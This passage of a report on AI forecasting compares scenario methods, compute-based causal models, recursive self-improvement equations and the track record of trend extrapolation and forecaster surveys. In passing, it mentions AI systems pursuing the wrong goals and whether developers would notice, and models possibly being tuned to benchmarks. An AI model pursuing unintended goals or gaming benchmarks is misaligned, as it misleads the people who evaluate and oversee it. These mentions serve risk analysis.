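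For each scenario, the team also estimated the largest training run and the best score on RE-Bench, METR's set of research-engineering tasks. A score of 1 matches a strong reference solution. In the take-off scenario, the best score rises from 0.75 in 2024 to 1.21 at the end of 2025. Readers could therefore start comparing the scenarios with real results within months of publication.

The compute estimates are cautious. They start from growth of 2.5 times a year in the plateau scenario and 3.5 times in the take-off scenario, and growth slows after that. Epoch AI's trend for 2010 to 2024 was nearly 5 times a year. Even the take-off scenario assumes that limits on power, chips and data will keep growth below that trend, so extending the trend would give larger training runs than any of the five scenarios assumes. The team stresses that capability need not follow compute.

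### Official exercises

The UK Government Office for Science used a similar procedure, described in *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026). The first version of the scenarios, developed in 2023 with more than 70 experts, had five uncertainties with two extreme outcomes each, giving 32 combinations. Checking each outcome against every other reduced these to 13, and the experts voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative. The June 2026 update has six uncertainties because it separates job losses from AI adoption.

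AI progress slows in two of the updated scenarios, continues in two, and accelerates sharply in "Take-Off". By 2030, AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks in the slow scenarios, and outperforms experts at virtually all of them in Take-Off. These descriptions could be graded roughly in 2030, but they leave out when the scenarios diverge. The Government Office for Science gives no likelihoods and expects the real future to include elements of every scenario. That is reasonable for testing a policy, but it makes the set of scenarios almost impossible to prove wrong.

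Aires Gomes, Crichton-Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Building a European AI Ecosystem of Excellence*, brought 21 experts to a workshop on Europe in 2045. The scenarios combined four two-way choices, including whether AI capabilities grow exponentially or logarithmically (ever more slowly). Participants wrote imagined headlines from 2045 and marked logical faults in one another's scenarios with coloured dots. From the 16 possible combinations, the organisers then chose two that were coherent and clearly different. One has fast growth and widespread automation, and the other has slower growth led by governments. Each scenario keeps one growth pattern for the whole period, so none of the combinations includes a sudden switch between the two patterns, which is the change a forecaster would most want to anticipate.

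The OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty et al., February 2026) presents four scenarios for how AI might advance or slow down by that year. According to a summary in the OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*, they range from stalled to accelerated progress and draw on expert input and a trial version of the OECD's AI Capability Indicators. The range includes a plateau and a change of slope, and forecasters could repeat the measurements with the indicators to see which path AI is following. This would make the scenarios more useful to them than a story with no scale for measuring progress.

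### Adding time and shocks

Standard cross-impact balance finds stable states but doesn't show how the world moves between them over time. Two papers from April 2026 propose ways to show this, using Germany's energy transition as their example.

In *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (Ross and Ross, 2026), a single language model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, plays five experts who argue about the scores. The table has 15 factors with three states each. The simulation runs from 2025 to 2050 in five-year steps, each starting from the result of the last. The simulated experts also rate their confidence in each score from 1 to 5, and this rating sets how widely the score varies across 10,000 runs.

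The runs include two types of random shock. A structural shock changes the influence scores themselves, as if the world worked differently from what the experts believed. A dynamic shock temporarily raises or lowers the total for a state, and part of it carries over into the next period:

η(t) = ρ × η(t − 1) + u(t)

Here η is the shock, ρ is the share that persists and u is a new random disturbance. A shock can move a factor into another state if the two states had similar totals.

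The dates this produces need careful reading because they depend partly on chance. In the pathway that the simulated stakeholders selected, German climate policy becomes strict in 2045. That year comes from a random draw based on the experts' probabilities that policy would change in each period. In another run, policy could tighten in 2035 or never. Ross and Ross also acknowledge that their method does not explicitly model breaks in which the system itself changes.

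*From transient shocks to unexpected outcomes* (Ross, 2026) uses the same data to separate the possible reasons for a surprising result. One set of 500 runs has an especially strong shock in 2030. Other sets use alternative influence tables, each representing a different kind of world, or treat the table as uncertain. A final set has only background shocks, for comparison. When the table was treated as uncertain, 14 of the 500 runs (2.8 percent) ended with high emissions. None or almost none of the runs in the other sets did, so an analyst who relied on the experts' best estimates would probably have missed that outcome.

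Ross also measures how far each scenario is from consistency. Each factor's margin is the score of its chosen state minus the score of the best alternative, and the scenario's margin is the smallest of these. A negative margin means that at least one factor is under pressure to change. In the runs with the strong shock, 43 percent of periods ended in an inconsistent state, partly because Ross limited the number of updates in each period. The model can now show a world in transition, which is an improvement for anyone interested in breaks.

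The 2.8 percent depends on Ross's assumption that the uncertainty in each score doubles in the second period, triples in the third and continues to grow, so it is not the probability that Germany will have high emissions. In the invented AI example, suppose the experts give the influence of fast growth on light regulation a score of −1, with a standard deviation of 1.5, the value that Ross and Ross use for the lowest confidence. If the other scores stay fixed, there is a 25 percent chance that the sampled score is zero or higher, which creates the second stable state. The chance rises to 37 percent when the standard deviation doubles, and approaches 50 percent as it increases further. The possible break looks more likely in later periods only because the analyst assumed more uncertainty about them.

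Ross acknowledges this limit, describing the method as "structured expert judgement stepped through time". Its pathways are suitable for testing a plan against surprises, but he warns against treating them as validated dynamics. The model can also switch between influence tables during a run, but the analyst has to write the rule for switching, so the model is working out the consequences of a break that the analyst supplied.

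### Do consistency tests remove the surprises?

The experts' scores describe how they think the world works, so a consistency test favours futures that fit their beliefs. Surprises often contradict those beliefs. Ross cites a related criticism by Salo and colleagues, who found that consistency rules in risk assessment can admit very few scenarios or none, and may fail to give cautious estimates of risk. Sampling different scores helps if the experts misjudged an influence, but it can't reveal a factor missing from the table.

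The Centre for Future Generations' exclusions remove one of the most consequential surprises in its grid, a Chinese developer more than a year ahead of everyone else. Unless there is an international agreement, the team rules out the combination of a clear front-runner and a narrow American lead over China, which it treats as contradictory. It defines a clear front-runner as a developer at least a year ahead of its competitors, and a narrow lead as the best American developer being less than a year ahead of the best Chinese one. By these definitions, both are true if a Chinese developer is more than a year ahead, because an American developer that is behind is also less than a year ahead.

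Other cases were dropped for practical reasons. The Centre for Future Generations left out the case in which powerful downloadable models cause no large-scale misuse, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more for policy. It also considered a "discontinuous take-off", in which a developer goes from half-automated AI research to superintelligence in less than a month, but did not make this one of its nine factors because it thought the main effect would be a higher risk of AI systems pursuing the wrong goals.

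Selection can also make surprises too common among the published scenarios. The Centre chose its final scenarios partly because they were thought-provoking and diverse, and British experts voted for variety. If two of five scenarios end in disaster, we can't infer that the chance of disaster is 40 percent.

Still, a written test has an advantage over an analyst's unexplained choice, because someone else can find the exclusion and reverse it. A feedback loop can also stabilize a combination that nobody had proposed. To keep the surprising cases in view, an analyst can publish the near misses along with the consistent scenarios. In the original invented table, four of the seven rejected combinations fail on only one factor, and the world passes through all four during the break, as it moves from ample-light-fast to tight-light-slow.

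Two of them would become stable if a single score rose by one point. Ample-light-fast would be stable if fast growth no longer pushed governments towards strict rules, and ample-strict-fast would be stable if strict rules reduced compute slightly less than the experts assumed. A forecaster who expects AI progress to slow should therefore watch whether governments tighten the rules after rapid advances, and whether developers can still get enough chips under those rules.

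## Causal models that take trends as inputs

Much AI forecasting mixes the two methods. In a hybrid model, the forecaster extrapolates the inputs to AI progress, such as spending on chips, and then assumes causal links from those inputs to capabilities. The trends give the forecast dates, which influence tables lack, and the causal links let it depart from the trend line.

| Model | Extrapolated inputs | Assumed causal links | Central date when published |
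|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors (2020) | Spending, chip prices, software efficiency | Enough compute produces transformative AI | About 2050 |
| Davidson's takeoff model (2023) | The same | AI also takes over research tasks, which speeds up progress | 2040 to 2043 |
| GATE (2025) | The same | Automation also makes the economy grow, which pays for more compute | 2034 |
| AI Futures Model (2025) | METR's time horizon, compute, research staff | AI writes the code for experiments, then learns to choose them | Early 2030s |

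The dates refer to different events. The first is for AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, the next two are for AGI, and the last is for AI that can replace a company's programmers.

### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report estimated how much computation it would take to train transformative AI and when somebody could afford it. As Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* explains, she began with the amount of computation a human brain does. She then estimated how much computation it would take to train a neural network of that size with 2020 methods, and adjusted the answer for future improvements.

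Nobody knew the right requirement, so Cotra took a weighted average of several guesses. They included networks that learn tasks lasting seconds and networks that learn tasks lasting years. One guess counted all the computation in animal brains over the whole of evolution. On the supply side she multiplied three trends:

effective compute = spending × operations per dollar × software efficiency

Software efficiency measures how much less computation a newer method needs to reach the same performance. Effective compute therefore rises when developers buy more chips or adopt methods that need less computation.

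The date then comes from dividing the remaining gap in training compute by the yearly growth rate. GPT-3 had taken about 10²³ operations to train, and Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes the gap as about twelve orders of magnitude. Cotra's inputs implied that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year, or 0.56 orders of magnitude, so closing the gap at a constant rate would take about 22 years. Her full calculation allowed for many possible compute requirements and gave a median of about 2050.

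### How the 2050 estimate fared

Effective compute has in fact grown about 10.7-fold a year, according to Epoch AI data that John Crox used in a 2025 review of these models. At that rate, growing by twelve orders of magnitude takes about 12 years instead of 22. Astral Codex Ten reports that Cotra was close on spending and chip prices, so she more or less foresaw the boom in data centres. She did not account for training runs getting longer. Her large error was in software efficiency, which improved by 200 percent a year rather than the 30 percent she expected. Correcting only that number raises annual growth to about 8.3-fold and shortens the 22 years to 13.

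The 30 percent came mainly from one paper, which found, by retraining six image-recognition models from 2012 to 2019, that the computation needed to match AlexNet halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 68 percent a year. Cotra lowered this figure because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow test, but not for a transformative model that doesn't exist yet. Later research suggested raising it instead, because efficiency improves more slowly on an easy task, where researchers have already found the obvious savings, than at the frontier. Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on this component than on any other.

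Cotra moved her own median to 2040 in 2022. When Crox put Epoch's numbers into Davidson's later model, which has the same basic structure, it gave 2030 as the date for AGI. On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander takes this as evidence that the method was sound and one input was bad. A reply, *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors*, objects that estimating the compute requirement was the hard part and that Cotra got it seriously wrong.

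Crox's result supports Alexander on the narrow point, since changing the growth rates was enough to move the date by more than a decade. But 2030 matches only what many forecasters now believe, and no event has confirmed it or refuted 2050. Cotra's definition of transformative AI requires the world economy to grow at 20 to 30 percent a year, about ten times its present rate, and very capable AI could exist for years before that happened.

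Cotra's model was also overconfident, giving less than a 10 percent chance to dates as early as today's median forecast. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argued that it should have used ranges instead of fixed values for variables such as software progress. Ranges would have shown how much the forecast depended on a number Cotra had barely researched.

### Letting AI do the research

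The biological-anchors model does not include any effect of AI on the pace of AI research. Tom Davidson's 2023 takeoff model added this effect. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Davidson divided software and hardware research into many tasks, then estimated how much effective compute must increase to go from automating the first 20 percent of them to automating all of them. Each automated task frees people to work on the rest, which speeds up research. Faster research raises software efficiency and therefore effective compute, which allows more tasks to be automated.

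Automating the last few tasks speeds up research the most. Suppose research consists of ten tasks that take equal effort, and people must do every task that AI can't. If AI does two of the tasks without human effort, people can concentrate on the other eight, and research runs 1.25 times as fast. With nine automated, it runs ten times as fast. Automating tasks at a steady pace therefore speeds up research only a little for a long time and then a great deal, as long as nothing else, such as a shortage of chips for experiments, limits the work.

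GATE, which Epoch AI released in 2025, puts the same kind of research loop inside a model of the whole economy. Investors decide how much to spend on compute, the compute automates work, and the extra output pays for further investment. With GATE's median settings, AGI arrives in 2034. The AI Futures Project notes that neither Epoch AI nor Davidson claims to model progress well once AI does all the research.

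### When feedback outruns the trend

A short equation shows how these models can depart from a trend. Let A be software efficiency and R the research effort spent on improving it:

growth rate of A = A^(−b) × R^c

The exponent b measures how quickly improvements become harder to find as the software gets better, and c measures how much extra effort helps.

As long as people do the research, R grows about as fast as laboratories hire. If R grows at a steady rate n, the growth rate of A settles at cn/b, where the extra effort offsets the rising difficulty. A then follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so the causal model and the extrapolation give the same forecast.

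If AI does the research, R is proportional to A, because software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many artificial researchers on the same chips. The growth rate becomes A^(c − b). Every doubling of A then multiplies the growth rate by 2^(c − b), and growth speeds up if c is greater than b. Here is what happens with b = 1 when the first doubling takes six months:

| c | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
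|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 13 percent shorter | 2.9 years |
| 1.0 | The same | 5 years |
| 0.8 | 15 percent longer | 10.1 years |

Modestly different values of c change the time needed for a thousandfold improvement by a factor of more than three. With c = 1.2, the equation gives infinitely many doublings in less than four years, which is impossible, so some physical limit must apply before then.

Experiments also need chips, which better software doesn't produce. If effort depends equally on researchers and on compute for experiments, C, so that R = √(A × C), growth runs away only if c/2 is greater than b. With c = 1.2 and b = 1 it doesn't, and growth settles at 1.5 times the growth rate of C. Before automation, with human staff growing half as fast as C, it would have been 0.9 times. Automation therefore produces a lasting two-thirds increase in the pace of progress, but no explosion. This increase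 would still count as a discontinuity, and during its first year an observer could easily mistake it for the start of runaway growth.

### The quarrel over AI 2027's timeline model

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027* with a model that predicted when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that could do a leading laboratory's programming much faster than the laboratory's best programmers. The simpler version of the model extrapolated the trend in METR's time horizon to a length the authors judged sufficient, then moved the date earlier to account for AI's help with research.

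In 2025 a pseudonymous critic objected to the model, mainly because of the shape of its curve. In the model's faster-than-exponential case, each doubling of the time horizon took 10 percent less time than the one before. Infinitely many doublings then take only ten times as long as the first, so the horizon becomes infinite on a fixed date almost regardless of the data. If the first doubling takes five months, ten doublings take 33 months and twenty take 44. An AI whose horizon is a thousand times shorter today needs about ten more doublings, so it would reach the goal only 11 months later, compared with 50 months later on an exponential trend.

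The critic argued that the early date came from an assumption and owed little to the measurements. The choice of curve did matter, since the model's median settings gave January 2027 with faster-than-exponential growth and September 2028 with exponential growth. Eli Lifland, one of the authors, checked the critique for factual errors before it appeared. He accepted some of it and promised changes to the write-up, but disagreed about method. The AI Futures Project still prefers a curve that rises faster than an exponential, because AI that outperforms people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. This is a reasonable argument about where the curve ends up, but it doesn't show how soon the curve should begin to bend.

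In December 2025 the project acknowledged other faults. The old model had effectively set b to zero, so software improvements never got harder to find. A programming error had also exaggerated how much AI would help with research before the superhuman coder arrived. The replacement model, again with median settings, moved the date from January 2027 to December 2031. A smaller effect of AI on research accounted for about two of those five years. Updated settings, slower growth in compute and staff, and the need for experiment compute added about a year each.

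### The AI Futures Model

The replacement model has three stages. The first extends METR's trend to find the effective compute needed for an "automated coder", an AI good enough that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than give up AI for programming. This stage adjusts the trend for slower growth in compute and for AI's help with research. In the second stage, AI improves at "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them, until it matches the best human researcher. The third stage covers AI research that no longer needs people.

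Better research taste matters in the model because it gets more progress out of the same chips, while faster coding helps less and less once experiments are waiting for compute. With Lifland's median settings, taste alone doesn't cause runaway acceleration, since each doubling of research speed would take 20 percent longer than the last. In 38 percent of the simulations, though, successive doublings get shorter.

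With Lifland's settings, the model predicted the automated coder in late 2030. He moved his own forecast to mid-2032, mostly to allow for undiscovered mistakes in the model. Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's leader, expected it in late 2029. In his case, replacing the faster-than-exponential curve with an exponential one delayed the date by five years, so the previously disputed choice of curve still mattered under the new equations.

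In April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved the forecasts earlier, to mid-2028 for Kokotajlo and mid-2030 for Lifland. METR's trend had been faster than they expected, and Kokotajlo had cut the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, at 80 percent reliability, from three years to one.

By August the AI Futures Project considered it unclear whether any particular time horizon corresponds to an automated coder. It added two other ways to set the requirement, company revenue and coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes programmers. The simple version of the uplift forecast assumes that the gain above 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, the doubling time of the gain at five months and the level needed at 20:

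log₂((20 − 1)/(2 − 1)) × 5 months ≈ 21 months

This gives a date of about May 2028. The least reliable input is current uplift. Anthropic's employees reported an average uplift of 4, which would bring the date forward to September 2027. A METR study had measured 1.04 to 1.2, but METR thought those figures were too low because enthusiastic AI users were less willing to take part. Starting from 1.2 delays the date to May 2029.

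The project found it mildly encouraging that time horizons, uplift and revenue all led to similar dates, but conceded that its forecasters might have unconsciously chosen settings that confirmed their existing beliefs. The agreement is therefore weak evidence. Sarma and colleagues recommend that independent institutions test such models the way climate scientists test theirs, by challenging the main assumptions and comparing predictions with outcomes.

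One such comparison came within three months. The forecasters estimated from METR's November assessment of Anthropic that AI was speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7. Even under Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group, the August model's probability of an effect that large by then was below 4 percent. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect AI that matches the best human researcher to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. Kokotajlo had previously put the chance of this happening before 2029 at 50 percent.

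The new date came partly from discarding every simulated future that didn't show a speed-up of about 1.7 in November. The remaining futures had a median date of February 2027. Also requiring a speed-up of 1.2 in May made the date later. Simpler extrapolations of research taste, uplift and automation gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The February date is the least reliable of these, because it comes from simulated futures that the model's builders had thought improbable, and they are still unsure why the rest of the model was wrong.

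The episode complicates the case for both sides of the earlier dispute. The corrected model has sounder equations, but the faulty one may still predict the date more accurately, partly by luck.

### Is the feedback under way?

METR's assessment is the best public evidence that AI is accelerating AI progress. METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of Anthropic's current acceleration to AI, and Lorica notes that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. But Bot Mutiny reports that other factors probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure, 1.4, it gets when it includes other companies' models: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned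 to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

A twofold speed-up could occur in the early months of a runaway or after a permanent move to a steeper line, so it isn't enough to determine whether c exceeds b. A second measurement a year later would be much more informative, because in a runaway the rate keeps rising.

By contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report from October, finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research at Google DeepMind, although AI is automating some parts of it. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026), the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and Google attributed Argon's above-trend score to more compute and organisational investment.

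Six weeks later its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded more impressed. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement (AI that helps build its successors) a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. Google had released four Gemini 4 models in five weeks. But Faisal's *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (2026) points out that Kavukcuoglu didn't claim the process runs on its own.

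His remark and the safety report may both be right. If ideas are getting harder to find, AI's help can keep progress on its old trend when it would otherwise have slowed, so no acceleration will show. A developer can also release several versions of a model quickly without improving it quickly. The figures for code are ambiguous in the same way. The share of changes with roughly 75 percent AI involvement rose from 44 percent in April to 91 percent in September, yet people still had to guide or contribute to about 88 percent of changes. By the logic of Davidson's task list, the work that still needs people limits the speed-up.

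In the AI Futures Model, AI masters coding before research taste, so tests of taste help show how close AI research is to running without people. P-Zero Research has tested models' taste on tasks whose answers can be checked. The AI Futures Project reports that Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in preliminary results.

Taste matters for the equation because a researcher who needs fewer experiments is less limited by scarce chips. If AI went on to surpass the experts across whole research programmes, that would undermine the strongest reason for expecting growth to settle down. That is a big assumption, because tests of this kind end before anyone can tell whether a laboratory's most valuable decisions, such as which approach to back for a year, were right. Still, the tests directly measure what the AI Futures Project had inferred from how quickly AI overtook people on other measures. P-Zero's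 work led Lifland to raise his estimate of how quickly taste improves from 2.1 to 2.3 in the model's units.

### Adding public harm and regulation

The models so far represent chips, researchers and money, but hardly any politics. The AI Futures Project now explicitly assumes in its forecasts that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. Its model therefore leaves out events such as a law halting large training runs, which would break the trend.

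*Modeling Transformative AI Risks* (2022) presents a wider map of disputed claims, such as whether progress will be discontinuous or whether developers will notice that a system is pursuing the wrong goals. Arrows show which claims bear on which others, so someone who changes their mind about one claim can trace what else should change. The map was designed to include probabilities eventually, but it mainly shows where experts disagree and produces no forecast that observers could check.

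A system-dynamics model simulates a causal map using stocks, which accumulate like water in a bath, and flows, which fill or drain them. One such model from 2026 examines the prospects for a pause in AI development. In this model, greater capability leads to better tools and more investment, which increase capability further. Capability also causes harm, which leads to public grievance and then to regulation that slows capability growth. Activists speed up the step from harm to regulation, while companies with money at stake lobby against it.

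The outcome depends on the relative size of two rates, which a smaller version of the model isolates. One pair of equations that fits its described behavior uses the gap between capability and the limits on it. Capability grows at a times the gap and the limits grow at k times the gap, so the gap changes at (a − k) times its size. If a is larger, capability grows exponentially, and if the two are equal, it grows in a straight line. If k is larger, the gap closes and capability levels off. The closer k is to a, the more capability rises before it levels off. With k twice as large as a, it rises by the size of the original gap, but with k only 10 percent larger, it rises by ten times as much.

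By this reasoning, whether regulation causes a plateau depends on how fast governments respond as harm grows, and strict rules that arrive slowly may never catch up. The model's builders conclude that modest transparency laws could matter more than they seem to, if they shorten the time between an incident and the response.

The model can't predict when any of this would happen. It scores every variable from 0 to 1, with full AGI at 1, and its builders haven't yet tested how much the results change with the settings. It also represents accidents as a smooth "incident rate", although a single widely reported disaster is the most likely cause of a sudden pause. When a simulation produces an implausible outcome, the builders question the logic that led to it. This is a sensible way to find mistakes, but it would also remove outcomes that are surprising but correct.

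## How accurate trend extrapolation has been

Forecasts of the resources that go into AI, its test scores, and its effects outside the laboratory need to be assessed separately, because accuracy on one is weak evidence of accuracy on the next. An extrapolation can correctly predict resources but not what AI will then be able to do, or test scores but not effects outside the laboratory.

### Computing power

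In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that a computer would need about 10¹³ operations a second to match a human brain. He extrapolated the long fall in the price of computation to estimate when people could afford such a machine. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and writer, made a similar forecast in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), using a higher estimate for the brain and a faster fall in price. The table gives scores for both forecasts and for two later growth rates for training compute.

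| Date and basis | Forecast | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988, Moravec | $10 million buys 10¹³ operations a second | Before 2010 | 2003, for about $5 million |
| 1988, Moravec | $1,000 buys the same | 2030 | 2017, on a $699 graphics card |
| 1999, Kurzweil | $1,000 buys 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second | 2019 | About 1.3 × 10¹³ |
| 2018, doubling every 3.4 months | 550 times the training compute of AlphaGo Zero | May 2020 | 2 times |
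| 2024, growth of 4 to 5 times a year | 14 to 22 times the training compute of GPT-4 | February 2025 | About 20 times |

Moravec's price forecasts came true early. He had extended a steady exponential, while Kurzweil assumed that the growth rate would itself keep rising. Kurzweil's forecast was about 1,500 times too high, or nearly 200 times too high counting the low-precision arithmetic that suits neural networks. Moravec also expected his machines to have roughly human abilities, but the 2003 supercomputer did not have them. He had used the trend in hardware prices to predict when the computation would be cheap, and had separately assumed that cheap computation would be enough. The biological-anchors model had a similar record, with forecasts that were close on spending and chip prices but far off on software.

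The last two rows show what a forecaster would have predicted by extending published growth rates. Amodei and Hernandez found the 3.4-month doubling time in 2018. Their data ended with AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system from October 2017, and extending their rate from there to GPT-3, 31 months later, gives a compute estimate about 280 times too high. Much of the error comes from starting at AlphaGo Zero, which used far more compute than its contemporaries, so even the slower 5.3-month doubling time gives an estimate about 30 times too high. Farmer and Lafond's method would have had the same problem, because it also starts from the latest value.

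Epoch AI's 2024 rate was much more accurate. The comparison covers the 23 months from GPT-4 to xAI's Grok 3 and relies on outside estimates of both models' compute, since neither developer published a figure.

### From model error to test scores

Scaling laws probably have the best record of any extrapolation in AI, though only for prediction error. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI forecast its final error using models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute, and reported that the forecast was highly accurate. OpenAI also used models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute to predict how well GPT-4 would do on a set of short programming problems. That forecast was close too, except on the easiest group of problems, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

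The trend reversed on a task called Hindsight Neglect, where models had to judge whether a bet was a good one regardless of how it turned out. Larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones, so extrapolation would have put GPT-4's score lower still, but GPT-4 answered almost every question correctly.

Average scores across many tasks are easier to predict than scores on single tasks. In *How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?* (2024), David Owen of Epoch AI fitted curves to smaller models' scores on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult language tasks, and extended them to models with ten times the compute. The average error was 6 percentage points for the combined score and 18 points for individual tasks. An 18-point error makes many forecasts useless, since it can be the difference between a tool people can rely on and one they can't.

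Trend extrapolation also succeeded earlier, in chess. Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) recall in *Forecasting AI Progress* that Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965 in their 1995 textbook. They extended the line to predict that a program would overtake Garry Kasparov, then the world champion, in 1997. Deep Blue beat him that May. The forecast looked only two years ahead, but it used thirty years of data and a rating scale that already included Kasparov, and few AI forecasts have either advantage.

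### METR's trend after a year

The time horizon is the most closely watched output trend, and there is now a fair one-year test of it. Claude Opus 4.5, released on 24 November 2025, had a horizon of about five hours. Cotra later calculated the horizon that each published growth rate would imply one year later. She counted the year from January, but the starting model came out in late November, so her figures apply to late November 2026. Kinniment and colleagues published METR's new measurement of about a working week at almost exactly that time.

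| Basis | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Growth from 2019 to 2025 (doubling every 212 days) | 16 hours |
| Growth since 2024 (every 118 days) | 43 hours |
| Growth in 2025 alone (every 3.5 months) | 54 hours |
| Cotra's own median, for the end of December | 24 hours |
| METR's measurement, November 2026 | About 40 hours |

Extrapolating the rate since 2024 gave a nearly exact forecast. Extrapolating the long-run rate, the headline result of METR's 2025 paper, gave a forecast that was too low by a factor of about 2.4, or 1.3 doublings. The earlier illustration of Farmer and Lafond's formula assumed that annual growth varies by half a doubling, which makes a typical error after one year 0.54 doublings. The actual error was more than twice that, which suggests a change of slope rather than chance. METR's change of tasks may also account for some of the gap.

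Cotra concluded that she should have forecast the next year from the previous year alone. That rule would have worked here, but it rests on a single year. In 2018, compute had recently been growing faster than its longer-run rate, and anyone who extrapolated from the recent rate overshot by a wide margin. Cotra's revised guess in March of more than 100 hours by the end of the year also looks too high. At the recent doubling time, 40 hours in November would grow to only a little over 50 by the end of December.

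### Forecasters who used judgment

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, paid professional forecasters to predict scores on four benchmarks for June 2022. At the end of 2024, AI Digest, which publishes explanations of AI for the public, ran a similar survey about 2025 with 421 participants. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* assesses how accurate the later survey's forecasts were.

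| Due | Benchmark | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| June 2022 | MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| June 2022 | Recognising actions in video | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| June 2022 | Recognising deliberately altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% |
| End of 2025 | RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| End of 2025 | SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% |
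| End of 2025 | Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| End of 2025 | OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| End of 2025 | FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |

Seven of the nine medians were too low, including all four that missed by more than ten points. The two overestimates were off by 4 and 7 points. Adjusting the group's forecasts upwards would generally have helped, though the adjustment needed varied a great deal. On MATH the forecasters had almost nothing to extrapolate, because the benchmark was only a few months old and the best published score was 6.9 percent. They did have earlier scores for Cybench, but Epoch AI read their written explanations and suspects that they went wrong partly by reasoning from how hard the test looked instead of extending those scores.

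The 2025 group was unusual in that half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10 percent chance that this would end extremely badly. Yet those who expected such machines sooner predicted the year's benchmark results about as accurately as those who expected them later. Cotra, who came third, overestimated the results on almost every benchmark. She notes in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that the exception was FrontierMath, where OpenAI's o3 model raised the best score from 2 to 24 percent about a week after she submitted her answers.

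The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament allows a direct comparison between people and a trend line. Its 169 participants were specialists and superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of 172 questions whose answers are now known. On four AI questions, the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent, and the specialists gave them 24.6 percent. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, and the specialists gave it 8.6 percent.

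Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters didn't beat a simple algorithm that extended the current trend, or even one that assumed no change. The median forecast was considerably more accurate, but still didn't clearly beat the trend. This is good evidence for extrapolation as a starting point. However, most of the questions concerned subjects other than AI, and the algorithms benefited from slow-moving quantities and rare events that didn't occur, so the result doesn't show that a trend line would have beaten the forecasters on the AI questions. People also erred the other way, overestimating progress in green technology. Specialists expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and it cost $7.50.

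### How far below the line

A forecast can be lower than the actual result without being lower than the trend. Comparing a forecast with the trend requires a series whose growth rate was known when the forecast was made, and the time horizon is one of the few such series. Cotra's median forecast of 24 hours was above the long-run trend but a factor of 1.8 below the trend since 2024.

A second case comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's AI panel. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey of the panel that opened on 20 April, when the longest horizon at 80 percent reliability was 1.5 hours. The median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. Doubling every seven months from 1.5 hours also gives 3.4, so the panel's forecasts in effect extended the 2019 to 2025 trend, whether or not any panelist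 calculated it. The rate METR had published in January, a doubling every 131 days, gives 5.8 hours, 1.7 times as high. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos.

Two cases are too few to show how often people's forecasts fall short, and nobody seems to have made the comparison across all the contests. Both cases point to the same cause, however. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored his own forecasts and found that he had often chosen a number halfway between the old trend and the faster one. This was a reasonable hedge, because in early 2025 it was unclear which trend would last. In August 2025 he expected a FrontierMath score of 32 percent by the end of 2026 and 97 percent in 2030. AI scored 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026.

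Todd also blames part of the shortfall on a mistake in arithmetic. He had treated a rise from 10 to 12 percent as equivalent to an earlier rise from 2 to 4 percent, but steady progress on a logarithmic scale would double the score from 10 to 20 percent. The log-odds method, used for scores with a ceiling, gives nearly the same result at such low scores, about 19 percent.

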